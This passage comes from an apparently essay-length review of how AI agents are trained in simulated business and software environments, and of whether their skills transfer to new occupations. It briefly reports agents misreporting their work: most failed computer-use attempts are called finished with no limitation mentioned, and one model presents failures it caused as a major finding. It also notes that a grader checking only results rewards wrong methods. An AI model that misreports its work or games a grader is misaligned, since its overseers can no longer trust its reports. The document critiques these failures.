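A program can work as its author intended and still differ from the software in a real office. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their environments may have different business rules from real systems, and that they don't imitate slow connections or typical errors. The two-model test can't detect these differences, since it compares each program with its own description. A model that invents a company will probably write a procedure that agrees with the company's policy, unless someone asks for a contradiction like the one over the $25,000 rule.

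Generated companies may also contain too little data. *ProgAgent* (2026) kept the tools for each task the same but created four versions with increasing amounts of data. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 95% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts with the least data, but only 42% with the most. Its success rate stayed above 87% in set-ups that let it write programs to call the tools, so the difficulty was apparently in making many separate calls. An agent that does well with fifty invented invoices may therefore struggle with a real company's fifty thousand. This is fairly easy to fix, because the script that creates the records can create more.

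Repetition is harder to notice. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a language model tends to produce similar programming problems if it gets the same request repeatedly. The project instead gave the model a random combination of a programming concept, a piece of real code, and settings such as difficulty and field of application. This produced 259 million tasks, and even tasks about the same concept shared on average only 1% of their five-word sequences. Some repetition remained, as 73% of the tasks ended with "Good luck!" The tasks were written exercises rather than environments, but builders of environments can use the same method.

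However, tasks with different wording may still require the same work. Two tasks may name different suppliers and products, but both require only finding one mismatched quantity. *WorkGenesis* (2026) addresses variety more directly by spreading 20,000 generated tasks evenly over 65 occupations. In one task, a mechanical engineer reviews a plan to fit guards to a metal-forming machine, using drawings, data and safety booklets. GDPval covers fewer occupations, at 44, but even 65 is only about 7% of the occupations in O*NET.

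### Knowledge the model doesn't have

DeepSeek's results show that a model can write tasks that are too hard for it. The earlier model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved only 12% of a sample of the invented tasks on its first try, and GPT-5 solved 62%. One task is to plan a three-day trip with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A few lines of code can check such a plan, even though finding one takes a long search.

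Adding more constraints can't make up for knowledge a model lacks, such as how engineers diagnose a fault in a chip factory. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline for semiconductor work that starts from real situations reviewed by experts, because suitable training data is scarce. The model still builds the environments and generates more tasks, but people supply the subject matter. A search tool, like the one DeepSeek's agent has, can find published facts but not the habits of a particular accounts department.

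Filtering may make this worse. If builders keep only tasks that a model solves at least occasionally, they remove impossible tasks but also good ones that need knowledge the model lacks. Having an expert check the rejected tasks would separate the two, but it would require some of the labour that automation was meant to save.

### Whether coding agents can now make faithful copies

One reply is that builders no longer need to invent software, because coding agents can copy real software for a few dollars. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) offers good evidence for part of this claim. Coding agents rewrote five games and physics simulators. In tests over 100 complete episodes, four of the copies matched the originals exactly, and the fifth matched within a small numerical tolerance. The listed cost was five cents for the game Pong and $3.26 for a simulation of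 a running robot.

The method requires running the original next to the copy and comparing them at every step. That is possible for Pong and would be possible for Odoo, but a developer who has Odoo can train on it directly. For a closed product such as SAP, a builder would need access to a working installation and would have to try a great many combinations of settings. The low prices for invented business software are for programs that run but that nobody has compared with an original. *Agent World Model* reports that over 85% of its generation steps succeeded at the first attempt, but that is little evidence of whether real software behaves the same way.

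*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a way to imitate real software more closely without having its code. Employees and partner companies use DeepSeek's latest model in their normal work and can choose to send back records of it. From these records, DeepSeek builds imitation tools with the same inputs, outputs and restrictions as the original business systems. It also recreates the situations in which the model failed, so that the next version can practise on them. DeepSeek also trains the model to write such tasks itself and rewards it for making them difficult and correct, but says this ability is still "far from perfect".

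This partly solves the problem of missing knowledge, because the model no longer has to imagine what an office is like. It also makes the distinction between practice in advance and learning on the job less clear, since a mistake at work becomes the basis for a simulation used in training. But someone has to notice the mistake and agree to share the record, and a company that keeps its ledger private will not contribute its approval rules.

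## Testing whether skills transfer to work that was never simulated

No matter how cheap environments become, nobody will build one for every job at every company. Training in advance can prepare a model for the remaining jobs only if the skills it learns in simulation transfer to them. Laboratories may need thousands of environments or millions, depending on how much those skills transfer.

How well a skill transfers depends on how different the new work is. Suppose a model has learned to match invoices at a simulated company that runs on Odoo. Its later work could differ from that practice in four ways:

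- **A new task in the same environment.** The invoices and suppliers change, but the ledger and the tools stay the same.
- **New software.** The model matches invoices in SAP, or works inside a different harness.
- **A new occupation.** The model handles insurance claims, which take different knowledge and have different standards of good work.
- **A much longer job.** The model closes the books for a whole year instead of matching six invoices.

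Many training reports include only tests on new tasks in the same environment. As with Corecraft, such tests can't separate skill from familiarity with one set of tools and graders. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) recommends outside tests with their own graders, and says developers should not look at those results when they design rewards or decide when to stop training.

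### Practice in a single environment

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three. The four environments were WebShop, an imitation online shop; ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text; SciWorld, which simulates laboratory experiments; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. They differ in both software and kind of work, but none simulates an occupation.

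The untrained model almost never succeeded in two of the environments, so Liu and colleagues first had it imitate example sessions from every environment except Sokoban. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, three times for each environment. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, across the three environments the model did not practise in.

| Practice environment | Gain there, in points | Others, before | Others, after | Others, after practice with added clutter |
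|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| SciWorld | 20.2 | 24.8 | 22.5 | Not tested |

The model improved wherever it practised and got worse everywhere else, in all 12 combinations. Realistic training didn't prevent the decline, since practising on the abstract box puzzle hurt performance elsewhere less than practising on the household simulation. Liu and colleagues think realism matters less than how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task needs.

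Four environments are too few to establish this. The measure of planning is also crude, because it is just the average length of an attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps. WebShop scores 33.9, but the other three environments differ little, ranging from 42.0 for ALFWorld to 44.0 for Sokoban. The evidence about information is better because Liu and colleagues varied it directly, adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to half the practice attempts. For the three training environments they tried, this raised success rates in the other environments by 7.0%, 33.4% and 5.7% in relative terms. A simulated office full of irrelevant emails may therefore be better practice than one without them. But the irrelevant text only reduced the harm that training did in other environments, where the average success rate never rose above its level before training.

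The imitation stage made skills in the three environments it covered more durable, but it made skill in Sokoban, which it left out, more fragile. After practice in WebShop, the success rate in Sokoban fell by 36% for a model that had gone through this stage and rose by 2% for one that had not. If larger models behave similarly, a laboratory can protect the skills it includes in this stage but weaken its models' hold on those it leaves out, which make up most of the long tail.

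*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training in a single environment usually brings modest gains in others but sometimes causes sharp losses. After 7-billion-parameter models practiced in BabyAI, a simple grid game, their success rate on WebShop fell from 28.59% to 10.25%. Laboratories train on many environments at once, so the more important question is whether variety turns these losses into gains.

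### The argument for more kinds of environment

The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need to train in environments with meaningfully different rules to cope with unfamiliar ones. It defines an environment as a set of rules that software can run, covering which actions are possible, how the world responds, what the agent sees and what feedback it gets. A developer can expand training in three ways. *Trajectory scaling* means running more rollouts on the same tasks, such as the same six invoices. *Task scaling* means adding tasks under the same rules, such as new invoices for the same ledger. *Environment scaling* means adding software with meaningfully different rules. Creating fifty Odoo companies that differ only in their suppliers and bills would therefore count as task scaling.

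They express the goal of training as

$$\max_{\pi,\,L}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\big[\,J_E(\pi, L; K)\,\big]$$

Here *E* is an environment drawn from a broad distribution *p(E)*, π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and *L* is its way of updating its memory or weights from experience. *J* is how well the agent does in *E* after *K* steps of adapting to it. An agent can raise its score by learning a new environment quickly as well as by arriving prepared. The position is therefore compatible with learning on the job, and on this view varied practice is a way to train that ability.

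Zhang and colleagues discuss three objections. The quality of environments may matter more than their number, a company whose software never changes may need only more tasks, and invented worlds may teach habits that are useless in real ones. They mostly accept the second objection and say their claim applies when the rules change.

If the claim is right, spreading a fixed number of tasks over more kinds of environment should make the model better in unfamiliar ones, and adding tasks to a single environment should help less and less. Corecraft counts against the strict reading that variety is *necessary*, because Mehta and colleagues trained their model in one shop and it improved at tasks in 32 other applications. The weaker claim that variety helps is more plausible.

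### Testing the value of variety

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first prediction directly. Qwen3-8B received either 20,000 invented problems that required writing a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, or 5,000 of those and 5,000 of each of three other kinds. The other kinds required predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or finding an input that makes a test fail.

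The model with four kinds of practice did significantly better on mathematics, which neither model had practised in this experiment. On programming, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in ten. The four kinds of practice also led to better results in mathematics than practice on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, both for this model and for Llama-3.1-8B. Increasing the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000 added little.

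This comparison is clean because the total number of problems stayed the same. However, the benefit could come from the similarity between mathematics and some of the added kinds of problem, rather than from variety itself. Predicting a program's output, for example, means working through a calculation. The problems were also short exercises that involved no office software.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, studied tool use instead. They generated 85 environments with 842 tools, in areas such as finance, travel and office work, and trained three small Qwen3 models by imitation and then reinforcement learning. On BFCL's multi-turn test, which uses unfamiliar tools, the 8-billion-weight model rose from 41.25% to 49.00%. The researchers also trained on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments. Scores rose with each increase, but more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85.

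They read this as diminishing returns, perhaps because later environments repeat earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the first gain would be two and a half times as large as the second even if every environment were equally useful. The experiment supports the idea that more environments help, but provides very little evidence of where the benefit runs out.

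Comparing whole collections shows that size alone is a poor guide. Xu and colleagues also tested models from two other projects, all based on Qwen3-8B.

| Training collection | Environments | Tasks | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 29.23 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.40 |
| EnvScaler, by Song and colleagues | 191 | 11,572 | 32.72 |
| *Agent World Model* | 526 | 3,315 | 28.65 |

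The largest collection produced the lowest score, slightly below the untrained model's. The ranking is weaker evidence than the lack of any relation between size and score, because Xu and colleagues built the top-scoring collection and the projects used different training methods. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, suggests how much the method matters. It also drew on *Agent World Model*, but kept only about 2,000 of 10,000 tasks after removing those that seemed faulty, too easy or too hard. Its model gained 9.8 points on a retail customer-service test, whereas the model trained on *Agent World Model* in Xu and colleagues' comparison lost 13 points on the retail part of the same benchmark.

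*SPADE* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that more environments yield better generalisation. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a less steady relation in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*. They used a pool of 200 environments that the agent sees as images. When they trained on more kinds of environment while keeping total computation fixed, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell. One cause seems to be that different environments pull the model's weights in conflicting directions. A model trained on a mixture scored 10.7% lower than separate models trained on one environment each, though the gap was only 1.3% when the same environments were presented as text.

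When computation is fixed, adding environments also leaves less practice in each, so these results don't prove that variety is useless. Choosing environments well seems to help. Zhu and colleagues identified 72 abilities needed across the pool, such as finding a target's position, and picked 30 environments that together covered all of them with little overlap or conflict. Training on those 30 could beat training on the full pool. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* reports a similar result for command-line work, where training on less than 30% of a collection, filtered for quality, gave better results. A laboratory might therefore need fewer environments than the number of occupations suggests, if it can tell which abilities the jobs it hasn't simulated require.

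### New software and new companies

Changing only the harness can make a trained model much worse. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into five parts: the instructions, the tools, the format of returned results, the handling of old messages and the workflow. They made three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. One version of the tools, for example, replaces informative names with meaningless ones and adds decoys that do nothing.

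They trained models on general computer tasks in either one harness or 18, with the same amount of training in both cases. They then tested the models in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code, a real product not used in training. The table shows the success rates of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model on one of three benchmarks.

| Practice | Original harness | 18 unfamiliar combinations | Claude Code |
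|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

The model trained in one harness lost almost 12 points when the harness changed. Training in varied harnesses nearly eliminated that loss, with almost no drop in performance in the original harness. The advantage of varied training was smaller, at 3.6 points, in Claude Code, which differs in ways Bai and colleagues had not designed.

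The 18 training harnesses were chosen so that, for any two parts, each of the nine possible pairs of versions appeared in exactly two harnesses. With a smaller model, training on this selection worked better than training on 18 random harnesses. It also worked better than the same amount of training on all 243, although the full set included the test harnesses. If differences between office programs also combine in this way, a builder could cover pairs of features instead of every product. This would help a model use unfamiliar software, but it wouldn't teach the model an unfamiliar job.

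*AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to vary the companies themselves. It describes 4,783 generated business environments across 14 broad industries and 50 countries. Each has several connected services, along with rules that the software doesn't enforce. For instance, an event in one system may require the agent to create a record in another. The agent can learn these rules from documents inside the company, and the grader checks whether it followed them.

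After training on part of this collection, a 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model improved its score from 12.3% to 15.7% on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office work in areas such as email, calendars and human resources. A 35-billion-weight model improved from 24.8% to 28.1%. The smaller model's score fell from 9.2% to 5.6% in one of the eight areas. These are modest gains for so many simulated companies, but Jeong and Yoon did not design the environments around the test.

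More surprisingly, the smaller model's score on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition rose from 45.9% to 56.0% after practice in business software. Some of this gain may come from learning to finish within a length limit. Training penalised answers that ran too long, and Jeong and Yoon gave the smaller model a fairly short limit of about 32,000 tokens in the mathematics test. The larger model had a limit four times as long and gained only 0.9 points, but it already scored 91.0%, so it had little room to improve. Repeating the smaller model's test with a longer limit would show how much of its gain came from better reasoning rather than shorter answers.

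The collection is also less varied than you might expect from the number of companies. The smaller model practised 3,200 tasks at 2,313 companies, but every company has the same ten core tools for employee records, email and Slack, and most tasks centre on customer records. Half the tasks score at least 0.83 for similarity in wording with another task, where 1 means the same mix of words. A shipping broker and a dental supplier may need different expertise, but an agent that only updates a customer record and posts a message does much the same work at both. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, much of this is closer to task scaling.

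### New occupations and longer jobs

The closest published result to a test on a new occupation comes from Surge AI, which sells environments. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, web research and scheduling, but no programming. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, rose by 5.8 percentage points.

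Ritchie and colleagues think the model learned to organise long tasks better. In an office task, an agent might have to decide which software subscriptions a company should renew. It could convert every contract to a monthly price to compare them, but overlook one that renews automatically next week. A programmer can make the same kind of mistake by fixing one function and forgetting what the repair was for. After the office training, the share of programming attempts in which the model ran formal tests nearly doubled, and its repairs were shorter and closer to the official ones.

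These changes fit the explanation but don't prove it. Ritchie and colleagues did not compare long office tasks with short ones, and they say the causal link is still a hypothesis. Still, it is encouraging that habits such as checking one's work seem to carry over to a different profession.

Longer jobs are a separate difficulty. If an agent does each step correctly 98% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it finishes 14 steps without error about 75% of the time, 28 steps about 57% of the time, and 200 steps less than 2% of the time. To help with long jobs, practice on short ones therefore has to teach the agent to find and fix its own errors.

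In *CrossEnv* (2026), models trained on workflows of at most 14 tool calls and then attempted workflows of up to 28. The share of checks they passed rose during training for models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but the smallest model got worse late in training. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model practised on 700 command-line tasks and then completed five of 20 software projects that take several hours, up from one before the practice. It completed them in a harness it had not practised in. With only 20 projects, a gain that large would occur by chance roughly one time in eleven even if training had made no difference. But the model also improved on five other benchmarks, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

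Long jobs also tend to involve several programs at once, and practising with each program alone may not be enough. *CompoWorld* (2026) compares training on 1,000 example sessions from separate environments with training on 1,000 from environments that builders had joined together. A model that imitated the joined sessions scored 33.33 on a test of office automation, while one that imitated the separate sessions scored 12.83. On two other tests, training on the separate sessions made the model slightly worse. Builders can therefore vary the combinations without inventing new software. However, several hours is far less than the months an employee takes to learn a job, and none of these studies tests anything close to that.

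### Skills the model may already have had

Keeping programming out of a study's training tasks doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has trained other models in large numbers of programming environments, so Surge's model had probably practised programming before it saw Surge's office tasks. Better work habits may have helped it use that skill. A probate clerk's work is a harder case, because the model may have read about probate but never practised it.

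Earlier training could make transfer look better or worse than it is. If practice on office tasks brings back a programming skill that the model had learned earlier but stopped showing, transfer looks stronger than it would in an occupation the model had never practised. If the model had already practised something close to the new office tasks, it has less to gain from them, and they look less useful than they are. Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened, because a company can publish a model's weights without publishing its training environments.

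It is harder to tell whether skills transfer in the strongest models, because laboratories don't publish the environments used to train them. A model that appears to transfer its skills to a new job may have been trained in an environment built for that job. The LessWrong reader who cited Claude's progress at Pokémon had to guess that Anthropic had not trained it on the game.

Model size is another limitation of the published studies.

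| Study | Largest model in the transfer test, in weights | What changed between practice and test |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion | Software and kind of task, in games and simple simulations |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | 8 billion | Subject, from programming to mathematics |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 billion | Software |
| Jeong and Yoon | 35 billion | Software, and subject in some tests |
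| Bai and colleagues | 30 billion | Software around the model |
| Ritchie and colleagues | 122 billion | Occupation and software |

Larger models might transfer more, but these studies don't show a clear trend. Jeong and Yoon's two models gained about the same number of points in office work. In Bai and colleagues' study, varied harnesses helped the smaller model more with GRPO training and the larger one more with PPO. Liu and colleagues found losses, but a much larger model that practised in thousands of environments might not suffer them. On present evidence, varied practice helps models cope with new software and probably improves general work habits. It is still unknown whether it makes them competent in an occupation they have never practised.

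### Withholding whole occupations

A laboratory could test transfer by leaving some occupations out of training. It would have to withhold whole families of jobs, because a model that has practised auditing has also practised much of bookkeeping. O*NET's 23 job families would be a reasonable starting point. The laboratory might withhold four, pick 20 occupations from them, and have a separate team write 50 tasks for each occupation. If each task took 17 hours, as in *TheAgentCompany*, writing all 1,000 would take about eight and a half person-years.

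The laboratory would then train copies of the same model on 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and more environments from the remaining families. It should do this twice, once with total rollouts fixed and once with the same number per environment. Otherwise, a result like Zhu and colleagues' could mean either that variety had stopped helping or that the model had practised too little in each environment. Training on several random selections at each size would show how much the results depend on which environments were chosen.

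Some of the withheld jobs should use familiar programs and others new ones, so that testers can separate the effect of an unfamiliar occupation from that of unfamiliar software. A few should be much longer than anything in training. Another copy of the model should practise the withheld occupations directly, to show what rehearsal could have achieved.

The useful number is the gap between that copy and a model that practised in *n* other environments. It might shrink roughly as

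$$G(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

Here *a* sets the size of the part of the gap that more practice elsewhere can close, *b* sets how fast that part shrinks, and *c* is the part that never closes. Halving the closable part takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many environments. If *b* is 0.5, a laboratory with 1,000 environments would need four times as many, or 4,000. If *b* is 0.1, it would need 1,024 times as many, or about a million environments. These values of *b* are illustrations, and the real curve may have another shape, but its slope would show whether Amodei's bet on variety is working.

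A large *c* would mean that some skills need practice in the occupation itself, no matter how varied the other environments are. The laboratory should therefore also let each model work through ten tasks from a withheld occupation, with feedback and a place to keep notes, before testing it on the remaining tasks. This would show whether more varied practice helps a model learn faster on the job.

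Only a laboratory can run the full version of this test, because it knows what its model has practised and can withhold occupations before training starts. It could train the released model on those occupations afterwards, so the test would mainly require computation and time. Outsiders could run a smaller version using a model whose training data is public. They could also invent an occupation with its own rules and software, which no model can have practised. But people have no accumulated experience of an invented occupation, so success at it would be better evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules than that it can do a probate clerk's job.

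## Work that cannot be copied and replayed

A test with withheld occupations would still cover only jobs that software can imitate and reset. In his June 2026 essay, Patel argued that much valuable work can't be imitated and reset. He argued that a job is trainable only if its result can be checked and the work can be replayed, a quality he calls "grindable".

Programming meets both conditions. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository with a missing feature and see which of them add the feature. Online shopping meets only one. Anyone can check whether an agent ordered the right item, but a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout at Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

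Identical copies matter because a model learns little from each attempt. GRPO compares attempts that began at the same point, so a higher reward must come either from something the model did or from chance, and chance averages out over many attempts. If the starting points differ, an attempt may also go well because the customer was easier to please, and the model needs far more attempts to find out which of its own choices helped. A salesperson can learn from a single lost sale by thinking about why it fell through. Patel's argument is therefore partly about today's training methods, since a model that learned as much from one attempt as a person does wouldn't need the copies.

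### What has happened to computer use

Patel offered this as an explanation for why computer use, which means operating software through a screen with clicks and keystrokes, had improved more slowly than mathematics and programming, although its results are often just as easy to check. He mentioned other likely causes, such as a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the length of video, which takes up about a million tokens per hour. But he thought people underrated the lack of copies, and he expected a lot of progress once models could themselves write faithful imitations of applications.

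Six months later, models now do well on short tasks of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, where the agent sees only screenshots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all score 98%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the best models.

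Longer tasks are harder for AI agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and respond to a new email that changes the task halfway through. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with credit for partial work. It scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person two minutes.

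Newer models have improved on this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and needs about half the time per task. These figures may include credit for partial work, so they aren't directly comparable with the 20.6%.

This progress fits Patel's explanation but doesn't prove it. Laboratories bought and built many copies of websites and applications, and scores rose. But models also got better at reading images over the same period, and outsiders can't separate the two effects. OSWorld 2.0 does show the problem Patel describes, since it uses its own copies of 31 websites because live ones block bots and change their layout.

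The remaining mistakes have less to do with replay. Artificial Analysis audited seven models and found that misread screens caused between 48% and 100% of each one's lost points. Agents also rarely noticed their errors. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitation. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored computer tasks step by step and found that some models still click in the wrong place. On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, agents handled the controls well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped final checks. These mistakes all happened in copies that software can reset, so laboratories can train on them.

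Computer use had too few copies only because nobody had built more. Some other work can't be copied, or isn't worth the cost of copying.

### Firms that take years to succeed or fail

Patel asked what environment could train an AI to build a space-launch business as well as Elon Musk did. It may take years to learn whether a new firm's founder chose well, and running many attempts in parallel doesn't shorten the wait. Parallel attempts can also interfere with one another. If a developer had 64 agents open the same shop in the same town, they would compete for the same customers.

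An earlier reward would shorten the wait but might encourage the wrong behaviour. Andon Labs let AI models run 15 real businesses with $1,000 of starting capital each. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a machine-written digest of the experiment, none had made a profit after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 on average, by avoiding advertising and sales. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to earn revenue, $698 in total, but lost $203 on average.

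Few human founders would be in profit after three days either, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether AI can build a company. But it shows a problem with rewarding early results. If a developer had trained these models on their profit after 77 hours, the training would have favoured the one that didn't try to sell anything.

Simulations could still teach much of a founder's routine work. An agent can practise setting a price that covers its costs, predicting when the cash will run out or deciding whether to extend credit to a late payer, and a program can check much of this within minutes. A simulated market can also run through five years in an afternoon. But its customers' preferences come from the builder's assumptions or the model that plays them, so an agent can't use it to discover a product that real people will like.

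### Elections and lawsuits

Another of Patel's examples is Lyndon Johnson's 1948 campaign for a US Senate seat in Texas. Nobody can run that election again with a different speech, and comparing it with other elections helps little if the only feedback is who won. Suppose a tactic raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which would be a large effect in politics. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,600 campaigns with the tactic and 1,600 without it. Politicians learn from much more than the result, including polls, donors' complaints and an aide's account of why a speech failed.

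A reader who commented on Dwarkesh Patel's December 2025 essay suggested a useful way to tell which jobs are hard in this sense, which is to ask whether many copies of a model could pool their experience of the job. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

By that standard, many lawsuits are easier than wars or elections. Every case happens only once, but courts hear many disputes over unpaid invoices, and an agent could use what it learns from one to decide what to try in the next. A constitutional challenge that comes up once in a generation is more like a war.

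Old cases can also provide practice. A builder could give an agent the file of a closed lawsuit up to a certain date and ask for the next motion. But the file shows only how the judge responded to the argument the lawyer made. If the agent proposes a different argument, someone has to guess whether it would have worked. An AI judge can make that guess, but then the agent learns what persuades the AI judge. The model's pretraining data may also have included the verdict.

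A grader can more safely check whether the agent found the decisive document, cited real precedents and met the filing deadline. Law students prepare similarly, by arguing invented cases in moot courts, and then spend years working under experienced lawyers.

Patel put day trading on the same list, but it partly differs from the others because the profit is known the same day and a builder can replay recorded prices as often as needed. However, these prices don't react to the agent's orders, and a strategy that made money last year may fail once other traders copy it.

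### Knowledge that exists in one workplace

The biologist's search for macrophages on her laboratory's slides can be replayed, because software can copy an image of a slide endlessly and she can check an answer in seconds. The obstacle is instead the cost, because few other people would pay for a skill that fits only those slides. Dwarkesh Patel thinks that an ordinary job contains a hundred such tasks every day, and that they change from one day to the next.

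A supplier is unlikely to simulate her laboratory, but it could simulate joining a laboratory. It could take public images of cells and vary the staining, brightness and magnification to create a thousand imaginary laboratories. In each, the agent would see five labelled slides and a short explanation before classifying new ones. Training would then reward the agent for learning a local rule from a few examples. This is close to the goal proposed by Zhang, Kong and colleagues, in which an agent is scored after it has had some time to adapt.

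Builders have begun to do something similar with written rules. Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* describes environments in which an agent must follow a 100-page company handbook. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with a contract software company to turn contracting work into training tasks. One aim is to train models to understand a company's business rules. A future customer's rules will differ from those in the training tasks, so the useful skill is finding and applying whatever rules a company has.

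Models don't always absorb local knowledge even when they are given it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the results by the standard for staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best and met 65% of the criteria. For one task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

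A single chart is weak evidence, and the models' problems weren't all of this kind. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. A researcher at any organisation should have caught that mistake. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models also fell short of the staff standard. But Epoch has partly automated making basic charts, since Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try.

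### Outdated instructions in a company sale

Halluminate, the startup that builds simulations of financial work, published a test in August 2026 that bears on whether agents lack local knowledge or a general skill. The test, called the Westworld Finance Diligence Bench, has 88 problems from due diligence, the process of examining a company before buying it. Halluminate used anonymised data from real private deals, and people who work on such deals wrote and reviewed the problems. The agents work on simulated desktops, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

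Shao reports that Halluminate tested seven leading models and that the highest average score was 51%. One problem required the agent to mark up changes to a statement of work, a document that sets out what one party will do for another. The agent had 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads and notes from four meetings. The terms of the deal kept changing, so it had to find the latest instructions while leaving certain other provisions alone. Across the test, agents left out required changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that had since been replaced.

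The latest terms of a deal are local knowledge that no training before release could include. The agents had those terms in their files, but they did not reliably check whether a later message had changed an earlier one. The accounts-payable agent that followed an outdated procedure and missed the $25,000 rule made much the same mistake.

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a general skill is missing. Its 21 finance tasks take a professional 27 hours on average, and experts confirmed that each task's files contained enough information to complete it. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, still met only 57.6% of the criteria. In a lending task, agents correctly calculated how much a company could borrow, but from the wrong earnings figure. In an acquisition task, several agents noted that the buyer could choose the closing date, but none of the leading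 models' attempts found that the buyer could save $1.25 million by moving it. When a chief financial officer and an analyst disagreed, agents made little effort to find out who was right.

A grader can check for these failures. One item in *AA Briefcase Lite*, a collection of office tasks, concerns an egg producer's market share. An answer loses marks if it gives 15%, a figure from an outdated draft in Slack, or if it averages that figure with the refined one. A builder could plant thousands of such contradictions in simulated companies and reward agents for resolving them correctly. Such training could plausibly supply much of what the agents in Halluminate's test lacked.

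Halluminate sells environments, though, so a low score is good advertising for them. Hahn and colleagues object that its leaderboard counts only the final output, not whether an agent can show where each number came from. In training, a grader that checks only the result will reward a wrong method that happens to give the right number.

More importantly, a test that experts have checked can be solved can't show how often real work depends on something nobody wrote down. If a partner at the firm mentions in a corridor that a client hates earn-outs (payments that depend on later results), the agent won't find that in 160 files. Practice can at most teach it to suspect that something is missing and ask.

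A laboratory could also test whether a model that learns to check for later instructions in one field does so in others. For example, it could train the model on contradictions in company sales, then test it on a hospital's revised treatment guidelines. If the model improved only at company sales, it would need separate practice for every field.

### A toy model of the long tail

The following toy model shows how much it matters whether simulations reach rare work. All its figures are invented. Suppose the economy contains a million kinds of task, and the frequency of each is proportional to one over its rank. The most common kind then comes up twice as often as the second and a thousand times as often as the thousandth. If laboratories simulate the *n* most common kinds, they cover this share of all work:

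$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{1{,}000{,}000} 1/r}$$

The sum in the denominator is about 14.39. For the top 10,000 kinds the numerator is 9.79, so simulating 1% of all kinds covers 68% of the work. For the top 100,000 the numerator is 12.09, and coverage rises to 84%. Each tenfold increase in the number of simulated kinds adds only 16 percentage points.

Most jobs involve more than one task. Suppose a job needs ten, drawn independently, and the model always succeeds at the kinds it has practised and always fails at the rest. With 84% coverage, it completes about 17% of jobs (0.84¹⁰). To complete half of all jobs, it would have to practise about 380,000 kinds of task.

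Transfer changes this a great deal. If the model succeeds at an unpractised task with probability *t*, its success rate on a random task becomes

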